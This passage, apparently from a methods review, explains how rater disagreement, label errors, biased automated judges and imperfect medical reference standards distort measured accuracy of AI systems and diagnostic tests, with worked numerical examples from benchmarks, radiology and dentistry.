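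Perspectivism fits a borderline insult much better. Chew and colleagues, whose model allows the true label to differ between annotators, imagine two people labeling the remark "You're being ridiculous." One calls it offensive and the other doesn't, and each gives the same answer when asked again. Neither has made a mistake, so a single label would misrepresent one of them. But perspectivists still need a concept of error, because people can also fail by their own standards. In another example from Chew and colleagues, both raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss."

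Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a task has one truth or several. A single truth is plausible if some items confuse everyone and the raters otherwise behave alike, but there may be several if certain raters consistently side with or against each other whatever the item. They tried the test on 500 items from *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and later reviewed everyone's labels. Whether a reviewer accepted a label depended on the item (variance 0.94), how strict the reviewer was (1.16) and the pairing of labeller and reviewer (0.23).

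Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths fit these data better than one. The evidence looks more mixed. The items mattered almost as much as the reviewers' strictness, and a strict reviewer isn't necessarily seeing a different truth. They themselves warn that raters may agree with each other because they share a bad shortcut, or because they are experts and the others are novices.

A dissenting rater may know something the others don't, and this matters most for dangerous information. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are unsafe to mix, and the chatbot's answer contains enough detail to make a toxic gas. Of 20 raters, 19 see a helpful warning and pass it. The other, a chemist, realises that the instructions would work and flags it. A majority vote labels the answer safe. Keeping the full distribution of votes is hardly better, because it records the only informed judgment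 as a 5% minority opinion.

Whether the instructions would work is a question of fact, so the evaluator should rely on the chemist. Even if all 20 raters understood the chemistry, they might disagree about whether a useful warning is worth a small risk of misuse. The spread of their answers would reflect their values only in that case. An evaluator can ask the two questions separately instead of combining them in one label. The experts who flagged replies that the DICES majority passed may have had relevant knowledge that the majority lacked, like the chemist, or they may just have been applying company guidelines that the public doesn't share.

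### More items or more raters

Collecting whole distributions takes more raters per item, which leaves money for fewer items. Google researchers have studied how best to divide a fixed budget between the two. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice to one between asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant and asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals.

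*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the source of the table, compares two models in simulations based on real datasets. Model A gives each answer exactly as often as people do, and model B does the same with some random noise added. A is therefore better by construction, and the simulations estimate how many human ratings a test needs to detect this reliably (p ≤ 0.05). The table gives the smallest sufficient total number of ratings at one noise level, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that total.

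| Data | Scoring majority labels | Scoring whole distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Social media comments, toxic or not | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

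Scoring models by their majority label can hide differences between them. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. Model A labels it toxic 70% of the time. Model B replaces 30% of such answers with coin flips, so it labels the comment toxic 64% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%). With many answers from each model, the majority label is "toxic" for both. Under this scoring method, money is better spent on more comments than on extra raters.

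A score based on the whole distribution can detect the gap between 70% and 64%, but only if the human percentage is estimated precisely. The observed share is typically off from the true one by about 20 percentage points with 5 raters and about 5 points with 100.

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 well-allocated ratings can be enough. The first two points are convincing for measuring a range of opinion. The third needs more caution because the designs with the fewest ratings contain very few items. With 500 ratings and 80 raters per item, the DICES test covers only six conversations, and the test on job tweets covers one tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real chatbot might be reliable about politics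 and dangerous about medicine, and six conversations could easily miss that.

A follow-up study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled actual ratings and kept track of who gave them. This matters because one unusually strict rater affects every item they label. Accounting for such habits raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels on the toxicity data from 500 to 2,500, though one rater per comment was still best. On DICES, the best design for majority labels used 40 raters per conversation, so the rule that majority labels need few raters doesn't always hold.

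### Whose judgments count

The main objection to using distributions is that they depend on who was recruited. Of the 104 raters Aroyo and colleagues kept in the DICES pool, 49 belonged to Generation Z. Suppose half of Generation Z and a fifth of everyone else would flag a certain reply as unsafe. Then 34% of the DICES pool would flag it, but in a population that was one-fifth Generation Z, only 26% would.

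Distributions may also give weight to plain mistakes. If the 19 excluded raters had stayed in the pool and rated everything unsafe, a reply that everyone else rated safe would appear 15% unsafe. Under a majority vote, it would still count as safe. Perspectivists should concede that voting is more robust in this respect.

Supporters of keeping individual judgments can reply that a majority vote also depends on who is recruited, since a different pool of annotators can turn 51% into 49% and reverse the label. If a dataset records each person's judgment and background, researchers can at least see the problem and reweight the groups, which they can't do with a single label per item.

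Researchers can also look for mistakes directly. In *VariErr NLI*, four raters wrote down a reason for each label. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were, and a label counted as an error if the rater who had given it rejected it. This catches slips but can't catch sincere mistakes. The pharmacists with the outdated reference book would have defended their labels, and a rater who had misunderstood the task from the start might do the same. Evaluators still need to check the factual parts of a judgment against outside evidence.

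Models that predict how each rater would respond could make large panels cheaper, but they may underrepresent dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that such models generally work better for raters who tend to agree with others.

Reweighting has limits too. Only 13 of the remaining DICES raters were multiracial, too few to represent such a varied group with much precision. Reweighting also requires the evaluator to choose a population. For a joke about a minority, that could be everyone who uses the chatbot or only the people the joke is about, and rating data cannot determine which to choose.

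## How errors in the labels change a measured score

When a question has one correct answer, a wrong gold label makes the score wrong. The size of the error depends on how many labels are wrong, and the score is too high or too low depending mainly on whether the system makes its mistakes on the same items as the labellers.

### Unrelated errors

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share a of them right. Each gold label is right with probability q, whether or not the system gets that question right. The system's answer matches the label when both are right, which happens on a share qa of the questions. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives

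measured accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)a

If 95% of the labels are right, this becomes 0.05 + 0.9a:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 99% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% |

A perfect system loses credit on every wrong label, so it can score no higher than q, the share of labels that are right. The formula multiplies every gap between systems by 2q − 1, so the true gap of 9 points between the 99% and 90% systems shrinks to 8.1. The systems stay in the same order as long as more than half the labels are right.

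When a system is almost always right, most of its recorded mistakes are label errors. The 99% accurate system disagrees with the labels on 5.9% of the questions. For about five in six of those disagreements (4.95% of all questions), the system is right and the label is wrong.

Worse labels make systems harder to tell apart. If only 70% of the labels are right, the measured gap between any two systems shrinks to 40% of its true size, so a 5-point lead measures as 2 points. An evaluator then needs roughly six times as many questions to distinguish that lead from chance.

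When a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer rarely happens to match a wrong label. Measured accuracy is then close to qa, and the ceiling is still q.

### Shared errors

Suppose a system has learned to reproduce the labellers' verdicts exactly, including their mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, this system is right 95% of the time but scores 100%. A better system that is right 97% of the time, with errors unrelated to the labellers', scores lower, at 92.3%.

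A more general formula covers both situations. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, and s the share of questions on which the system and the label are both wrong. On yes-or-no questions they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured accuracy = 1 − (1 − a − s) − (e − s) = a − e + 2s

If an evaluator scores systems A and B against the same labels, e cancels out of the comparison:

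measured gap = true gap + 2(s for A − s for B)

Random label errors make two systems harder to tell apart, but if the worse system makes enough of the same errors as the labels, it can score higher than the better one. A system can't share more errors than the labels contain, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, shared errors can shift the gap between two systems by at most 10 points. A measured lead of more than 10 points is therefore real, apart from the luck of which questions were on the test.

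Systems often share errors with the test labels because the same process produced their training labels. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) points out that if developers correct only the training labels, the test still counts the model's improvements as mistakes. In that study, removing suspect labels from the training data never raised the measured score. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the apps that all three detection methods flagged made up less than 1% of the data. But the argument applies to any project that cleans only its training set.

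AI models also share errors, which matters when one model labels another's work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine automated judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question would count as sharing an error.

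Kim and colleagues then used individual models' answers as the answer key. Each key raised the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied it, because it counted wrong answers they shared with that model as correct. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that model had got wrong.

### Rankings after correction

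In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had crowdworkers check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

They then rescored 34 ImageNet models. On the full test set, the corrections left the ranking largely unchanged. But on only the images whose labels had been corrected, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

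Part of this reversal is inevitable because the original and corrected labels differ on these images, so a model that matches one cannot match the other. But the models that scored best on the original labels also reproduced the labels' mistakes most often. The choice of images may also have favoured some models. The algorithm used predictions from the model ResNet-50 to find errors and suggest corrections, which probably helps explain why ResNet-50 rose to second place.

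The corrected images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to change the overall ranking much. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a benchmark made of images that models tend to get wrong, a selection that also concentrates label errors. When the researchers accepted additional correct answers, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors had been on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Rankings changed less than scores. Under a stricter rescoring of the half of the images that came from ImageNet, models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

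A shift of two places in a ranking can still matter if people care mainly about which system is first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers programs that work out which meaning of a word a writer intended. It says that when the leading systems in that field score within a point of each other, the few percent of labels that are wrong start to determine their order.

### A judge that errs more on one system

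The formulas so far assume that every system faces the same fixed labels. An automated judge instead labels each system's answers separately, and it may make more mistakes with one system than with another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula:

judged accuracy = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

Here sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If both equal q, this formula becomes the earlier one for unrelated errors. If the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity for two systems, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. But if either rate differs between the systems, the gap can change in either direction.

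Fiedler found such a case with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. These questions have an answer key, so Fiedler could check the judges against it.

| | Gemma's lead over Qwen | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | – | – |
| Mistral Large as judge | −12.7 points | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B as judge | −11.5 points | 0.18 | 0.53 |

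Both judges scored the wrong model higher, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so the usual statistics did not reveal the error. A correction that assumed equal error rates for the two models made the results worse. On mathematics questions, where the models scored within 0.3 points of each other against the answer key, the judges scored Gemma about 4 points lower.

The answer key may also contain some errors. But given the limit on shared errors, it would have to be wrong on at least 8% of the biology questions to account for the whole discrepancy, so the judges are the more likely cause.

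### Rare targets

Label errors distort measured sensitivity most when the target is rare. The panel described earlier reviewed 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 10 were unsafe. It flagged 9 of the unsafe responses and about 10 safe ones (9.9 before rounding), so it labelled 18.9 responses unsafe. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 10 unsafe responses, which include only 9 of those 18.9. The panel's 9.9 false alarms would be counted as misses. Measured against the panel's labels, the detector's sensitivity would therefore be 9/18.9, or 48%, although it missed no unsafe responses.

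Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formula for any detector whose errors are unrelated to those of the reference standard:

apparent sensitivity = (items that both flag) / (items that the reference flags)

items that both flag = N₁ × R × S + N₀ × (1 − R′) × (1 − S′)

items that the reference flags = N₁ × R + N₀ × (1 − R′)

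N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of true cases and non-cases. R and R′ are the reference's sensitivity and specificity, and S and S′ are the detector's. A perfect detector has S = S′ = 1, so the result is the reference's precision.

The table compares the perfect detector with two others. One catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and its errors are unrelated to the panel's. The other copies the panel's labels.

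| Detector | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True precision | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 48% | 100% | 90% |
| Unrelated errors | 80% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Copy of the panel | 90% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

The perfect detector's lead in sensitivity over the second detector shrinks from 20 points to 9, and the copy appears to beat both. If 100 of the 1,000 responses were unsafe, the perfect detector's apparent sensitivity would be 91%.

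Hospitals face this problem when they use language models to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases with different rates of disease and label error. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53%. (The abstract attributes this figure to a specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%.)

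When a disease is common, missed cases in the labels distort a model's score more than false alarms do. When 90% of patients were ill and the labels had a sensitivity of 90%, a perfect model appeared to have a specificity of about 53%. The reverse holds for rare findings, so people who extract labels for them should worry more about false alarms.

In their repeated simulations, Chavoshi and colleagues assumed that the model's errors were unrelated to the label errors, and the underestimates result from this assumption. They also worked out the best and worst cases if the two sets of errors are related. In one example, 30% of patients are ill, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the labels and both 80% for the model. With unrelated errors, the model's apparent sensitivity is 68%. Depending on how the errors overlap, it could be anywhere from 62% to 91%, compared with a true sensitivity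 of 80%. (They print 82% for the best case, but their definition gives 91%.)

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which an imperfect reference test leads to overestimating a new test's sensitivity. The reference test detects only half of typhoid cases but never gives a false alarm, and the new test detects 80% of cases. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test's apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%. The patients whom the reference test detects are then mostly the ones whom the new test detects easily, and the patients whom both tests miss don't count as cases.

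### Comparing two imperfect tests

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, studied how an imperfect reference affects comparisons between two medical tests. In a simulation they considered realistic, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were only slightly biased. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This agrees with the formula for the measured gap, in which errors shared with the reference matter only if one system shares more of them than the other.

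But the bias can be large even when the errors are unrelated. In the example of the two safety detectors, the measured gap was halved, and more than half of the panel's flags were false alarms. If the reference labels contained no false alarms, a difference in sensitivity would be unchanged.

Menten and Lesaffre also found that comparisons expressed as odds ratios were biased even when the errors were unrelated. For the two systems with true accuracies of 99% and 90%, the odds of being right are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, a ratio of 11. With 5% of labels wrong, their measured accuracies are 94.1% and 86%, and the odds ratio falls to 2.6. The difference in accuracy falls only from 9 to 8.1 percentage points.

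Researchers evaluated two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that doctors usually confirm by finding the parasite under a microscope. Microscopy misses some infections, so a test that detects them can seem to raise false alarms. When the researchers treated microscopy as perfect, the two tests' specificities were 78.3% and 81.5%. When they allowed for its errors, both estimates rose by about 13 points, to 91.0% and 94.1%, and the gap between them barely changed.

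### Items that split the experts

Label errors are usually more common on difficult items, where experts also disagree, but the formulas so far assume that errors are spread evenly. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this unevenness affects comparisons between experts and AI.

We can model an expert's agreement with a gold label as the flip of a biased coin. Suppose five radiologists vote on an X-ray and the majority decision becomes the gold label. If the vote was 3–2, another radiologist with similar training should match the label about 60% of the time. On 100 such images, the chance that this radiologist matches at least 80 labels is about 1 in 60,000. If nine in ten experts agree on each image, the chance is more than 99%. An expert's low score may therefore reflect how much experts disagree about the images more than it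 reflects the expert's skill.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists had supplied the labels, and three others had read the same images separately. Averaged over nine findings, the three matched the majority label 63% of the time when the five had split 3–2 and 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous. Both figures were close to the model's predictions.

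The researchers also tested four AI models, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives F1 scores for two of the four on two findings. Support devices are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Vote on the label | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices | 5–0 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
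| Support devices | All images | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | All images | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

On support devices, both models did slightly better than the radiologists where the labellers were split, but much worse where the labellers all agreed. The small lead on the split images is unimpressive, because the majority of labellers saw a device in 58% of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of 0.73.

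Gemini 3 looks nearly as good as the radiologists at spotting an enlarged heart overall, but only half as good on the unanimous images. This contrast is less certain than the one for support devices, because only about six of the unanimous images showed an enlarged heart and a few different answers could change the F1 scores a lot.

Split votes also make models harder to compare. In one language dataset, where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, Claude Sonnet beat a Mistral model by 20 points on unanimous items (89% against 69%) but by only 11 points on 3–2 items. On the X-rays, Gemini 3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 when the vote was unanimous but lower when it was 3–2.

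Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammogram readings, but these are weaker evidence. Two doctors had read each mammogram, and a third label settled disagreements. There was no separate doctor to test, so the researchers simulated one by picking a reference label at random. The AI trailed this simulated doctor by 42 points on mammograms where the two real doctors agreed and by 25 where they disagreed, but part of that difference arises because the method guaranteed the simulated doctor a perfect score when the real ones agreed.

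One recommendation is to report scores separately for each level of agreement among the radiologists who labeled the images. This is sensible because a single average can hide a large performance gap on the clear cases. But unanimous cases also tend to be the easy ones, and a specialist's skill may matter most on a finding that divides the panel, such as a faint shadow. The panel's vote is a poor measure of skill on such cases, but a later scan might show which radiologists were right.

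### Claims to match or beat experts

Earlier studies reported expert-level performance on CheXpert, where a model scored an F1 of 0.60 across five findings and radiologists scored 0.62. If many of the labels came from split votes, we would expect scores this close even if the model were much worse than the radiologists on clear cases. Finding no significant difference between a model and experts is weak evidence of the model's expertise when the experts score poorly.

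Like the classroom models in Hardy's study, a system can score higher than individual experts without having better judgment. Suppose that, for each image in a set, 60% of all radiologists would give one answer and 40% the other, and the gold label is the majority vote of five radiologists. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the label 68% of the time, while a single radiologist outside that group matches it only 54% of the time.

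A system can gain a further advantage from training on the same kind of labels it is scored against. Suppose 10% of a panel's labels are wrong. A system trained on the panel's earlier work is right on 88% of items and makes the same mistake as the panel on 8%. It scores 94%, because it agrees with the panel on the 86% of items where both are right and the 8% where both are wrong. An outside doctor who is right 93% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, scores 84%. The system scores 10 points higher than the doctor even though its accuracy is 5 points lower.

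The bias can favour humans instead. In the breast biopsy study, panel members' own first readings matched the final diagnoses more often than other pathologists' readings did. Greater skill may partly explain this, but the panel members' readings had also helped determine those diagnoses. If evaluators take their human baseline from people who supplied the labels, the baseline score will partly reflect those people's agreement with themselves.

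Imperfect labels can also hide the fact that a system is better than the experts. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%. An expert who is right 90% of the time and shares half of the labellers' errors also scores 90%. An expert with the same accuracy who shares more than half of those errors scores higher than the perfect system.

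## Bias from the reference standard in medicine

Medical researchers were judging new tests against imperfect references long before anyone scored AI systems, and they have named several biases that can distort the comparison. Some come from mistakes in the reference, and others from how researchers use it, such as giving the reference test to only some of the patients.

### An imperfect reference: chest CT for COVID-19

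Misclassification bias is the distortion in a test's measured accuracy that occurs when the reference standard gives some patients the wrong diagnosis. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that mistakes the test shares with the reference raise the measured sensitivity and specificity, while unrelated mistakes lower them, as with label errors in general.

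A study of 1,014 patients in China compared chest CT scans with swab tests for COVID-19. CT showed signs of the disease in 97% of patients with a positive swab, but also in 75% of those with a negative one. With the swab as the reference standard, that 75% counts as false positives. However, each patient's label came from a single swab, which can miss an early infection, so some of these patients probably had infections that CT detected and the swab missed.

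The swabs would have to miss a lot of infections to fully explain CT's low specificity. Suppose CT finds 97% of all infections and correctly clears 80% of uninfected patients. For it to clear only 25% of swab-negative patients, about 71% of them would have to be infected, which seems high even in an outbreak. If half of them were infected, CT's true specificity would be 47%, which is better than the measured 25% but still poor. Missed infections could therefore explain part of the result, but CT probably also raised many false alarms in uninfected patients, since other kinds of pneumonia can look similar on a scan.

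The 97% sensitivity may be too high. Early in an infection, patients' lungs may have shown few signs of disease, so CT could have missed many of the same infections as the swab. The study would have counted those patients as healthy and CT as correct. The paper acknowledges that it may have overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity. The swab may well have been the weaker test for finding infections, but the comparison couldn't show this because it counted every disagreement against CT.

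### Verifying only some patients

Partial verification bias arises when only some patients receive the reference test and the new test's result influences which ones. It is hard to avoid when the reference test is invasive. For example, doctors are less likely to thread a tube into the heart's arteries after a normal scan.

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The reference test is always right. Everyone who tests positive on the new test gets the reference test, but only one in ten of those who test negative do.

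| | All 1,000 patients | Patients who get the reference test |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, test negative | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, test positive | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, test negative | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

Sensitivity looks better than it is because 18 of the 20 patients the test missed never get the reference test. Specificity looks worse than it is because most of the healthy patients the test correctly cleared don't get it either.

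Pavlou and colleagues describe an example involving SPECT, a scan cardiologists use to look for coronary artery disease. The result can affect whether a patient goes on to angiography, the reference test. In one study, the scan had an apparent sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. After a statistical correction for the patients who had no angiography, the figures were 65% and 67%.

A popular summary measure, the diagnostic odds ratio, can hide this bias. It divides the odds of a positive result among ill patients by the odds among healthy ones. In the hypothetical study, it is 36 both for all the patients and for those who got the reference test, because the missing patients cancel out. This may be why two reviews that Pavlou and colleagues cite found that partial verification had almost no effect on the odds ratio.

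Differential verification bias arises when every patient gets a reference test but not the same one. A large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, included 131 patients whose scans were normal or nearly so. Only 57 of them had angiography, and 91% of these had no clot. For the other 74, the investigators relied on a year of follow-up, which showed no sign of a clot. Counting these patients as clot-free raised the figure to 96%. The 96% may be too high if some of them had small clots that dissolved without causing trouble, and the 91% may be too low if doctors sent the most worrying patients for angiography. The investigators concluded that the true figure was between the two, probably closer to 96%.

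A safety team has a similar problem if it reads only the chatbot replies that an automated filter has flagged. The team can estimate the filter's precision, but not how many unsafe replies the filter missed.

### When the test helps decide the answer

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test under evaluation forms part of the reference standard. It can make even a worthless test look good. Suppose a test flags 20% of patients at random. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and a separate examination finds 80 of them with no false alarms. If doctors diagnose the disease whenever either the examination or the test is positive, they diagnose 264 patients. The test flags 200 of these, so its apparent sensitivity is 76%. Since everyone it flags gets the diagnosis, its apparent specificity is 100%. Against the examination alone, its sensitivity would be 20% and its specificity 80%.

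One study evaluated X-rays and CT scans for finding faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. Its reference standard was whether neurosurgeons decided to operate on the shunt, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. If a scan wrongly looked normal, they were less likely to operate, so the study was less likely to record the missed fault. Pavlou and colleagues still consider the design reasonable because no independent gold standard existed.

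A milder version, diagnostic review bias, occurs when the person interpreting the reference test already knows the new test's result. A radiologist who has seen a positive ultrasound may search an X-ray of the same veins more carefully for a clot. An expert who sees a model's answer before writing the gold label could be influenced in the same way. Hiding the result from the expert prevents this.

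### Re-examining only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, researchers compare a new test with a reference and use a third test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. This biases the results in favour of the new test, although it seems like an efficient way to correct the reference's mistakes.

Suppose researchers judge a new DNA test for a bacterial infection against the old method of growing the bacteria in a dish. Each method is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right for 810 patients and both are wrong for 10, so they agree on 820 and disagree on 180. The measured scores depend on how researchers decide which method was right in those 180 cases.

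| How the 180 disagreements are settled | Score of the DNA test | Score of the old method |
|---|---|---|
| The old method counts as correct | 82% | 100% |
| A perfect test decides | 91% | 91% |
| A coin flip decides | 91% | 91% |
| A second DNA test decides, and agrees with the first 80% of the time | 96% | 86% |

When researchers recheck only the cases on which the new test and the reference disagreed, the new test's score can rise but not fall. Even settling those disagreements by coin flip would raise it from 82% to 91%. A perfect tiebreaking test would still leave both methods' scores one point too high, because the 10 patients whom both methods got wrong are never rechecked.

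The last row shows how an equally accurate test can appear better. For example, both DNA tests might react to harmless traces of dead bacteria, so the second would confirm many of the first one's false positives. The new test then seems to beat the old method by more than 10 points, although both are 90% accurate.

*DeepFact*'s re-examination of older fact-checking datasets had this weakness. Any benchmark has it if its owners recheck the labels that differ from a strong model's answers but not a random sample of those that match.

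### Judging AI against a reading of the same X-ray

Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. It can destroy bone, and dentists see the loss as a dark patch on an X-ray. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined what researchers had used as the correct answer in 44 studies of AI systems that look for the disease.

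| Reference standard | Studies |
|---|---|
| A person's reading of the same image that the AI saw | 33 |
| Not stated | 1 |
| A three-dimensional scan, used to check a flat X-ray | 5 |
| Examination of tissue | 1 |
| The outcome of treatment years later | 2 |
| A mixture of the same image and other information | 2 |

In 34 of the 44 studies, the reference was a reading of the same image or came from an unstated source. Eleven of the studies tested AI on cone-beam CT, a type of three-dimensional scan, and none had a reference independent of the scan.

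Readers of flat X-rays often miss this disease. Researchers X-rayed 67 teeth in the jaws of human cadavers and then examined the tissue under a microscope. Sensitivity was 16% with a single film X-ray, 27% with a single digital X-ray, and 38% when readers also had a second digital X-ray from another angle. Cone-beam CT reached 89%. In living patients, where researchers usually can't examine the tissue, ordinary dental X-rays had a sensitivity of 55% when measured against cone-beam CT.

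Readers also disagree about what the X-rays show. When two specialists independently read 1,717 of them, they disagreed on 22% of the teeth, with a kappa of 0.56. Even if they had agreed on every tooth, they would have missed any disease that the X-rays didn't show.

Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what a reported sensitivity of 90% could mean if the AI has learned to imitate its human labellers. A reader with a sensitivity of 27% would label 270 of 1,000 diseased teeth as diseased. The AI would flag 90% of these, or 243. It would also flag some of the 730 that the reader missed, but only at its usual false-alarm rate of 2%, which adds about 15. The AI would therefore find about 258 of the 1,000 diseased teeth and miss about three-quarters of them, even though the study would report a sensitivity of 90%.

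This calculation is not reliable enough to correct a published score. An AI might detect faint patterns that dentists overlook. There is some evidence that such patterns exist, since measurements of image texture have distinguished healthy bone from areas where cone-beam CT showed disease but readers saw nothing on the X-ray. A system that used this information would find more disease than the calculation suggests, and a study with same-image labels would count the extra finds as false alarms. But an AI might also flag the lesions that readers missed even less often than it flags healthy teeth, since small lesions deep in the bone are hard for anyone to see on an X-ray. A study with only the readers' labels can't distinguish these possibilities.

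The AI and the human reader make the same mistakes because they rely on the same incomplete information. This is not quite incorporation bias, because Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study in which the AI's output had influenced the human label. Hiding the AI's answer from the reader would therefore not help. The reference has to include information the AI did not have, such as a cone-beam CT scan of the same tooth.

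Researchers have evaluated one family of commercial software in both ways. One study compared it with an expert's and a trainee's readings of the same 20 X-rays and found a sensitivity of 92.3%. Another tested it on 339 teeth, using cone-beam CT scans that two specialists had read without knowing the software's results as the reference. The software's sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The two studies also differed in their patients and methods, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap. But the second study is more informative about disease. The first couldn't have shown that clinicians outperformed the software, because it treated clinicians' readings as the truth.

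If developers claim only that their system finds the dark patches experts can see, experts' readings of the same images are an adequate reference. The problem arises when a paper describes this as detecting disease. Even a visible dark patch may have another cause. In one collection of 1,611 lesions, 5.6% had causes other than infection or inflammation of the tooth's pulp, and among 236 surgical biopsies the figure was 42.4%.

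The review's 44 studies are not a systematic sample, so the 77% that relied on same-image or unstated references may not hold for the whole field. An AI model helped select and classify the studies, although the authors checked every classification of a reference standard against the original text. The evidence from human tissue comes from only two series of cadavers, and the 27% may be too low for living patients. But even at the 55% found with cone-beam CT, an AI with a reported sensitivity of 90% would have a calculated true sensitivity of about 50%.

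### Knee X-rays scored against two sets of labels

The choice of reference can also determine whether AI seems to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis on knee X-rays. The 51 students who completed the study were 15 to 18 years old and had no medical training. They judged the same 50 X-rays in two sessions 28 days apart, once with AI help and once without, in random order. In the AI session, they recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score and a heat map, and could then change their diagnosis.

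The X-rays came from a public repository that grades osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). By its labels, 25 of the knees were healthy (grade 0) and 25 had the disease (grade 2 or above). The researchers left out knees graded 1 (doubtful). They had trained the AI on other images with labels from the same repository, and they chose the 50 test images so that it would be right on 35 of them. They wanted it to be accurate enough for students to take seriously but wrong often enough to reveal who trusted it too much.

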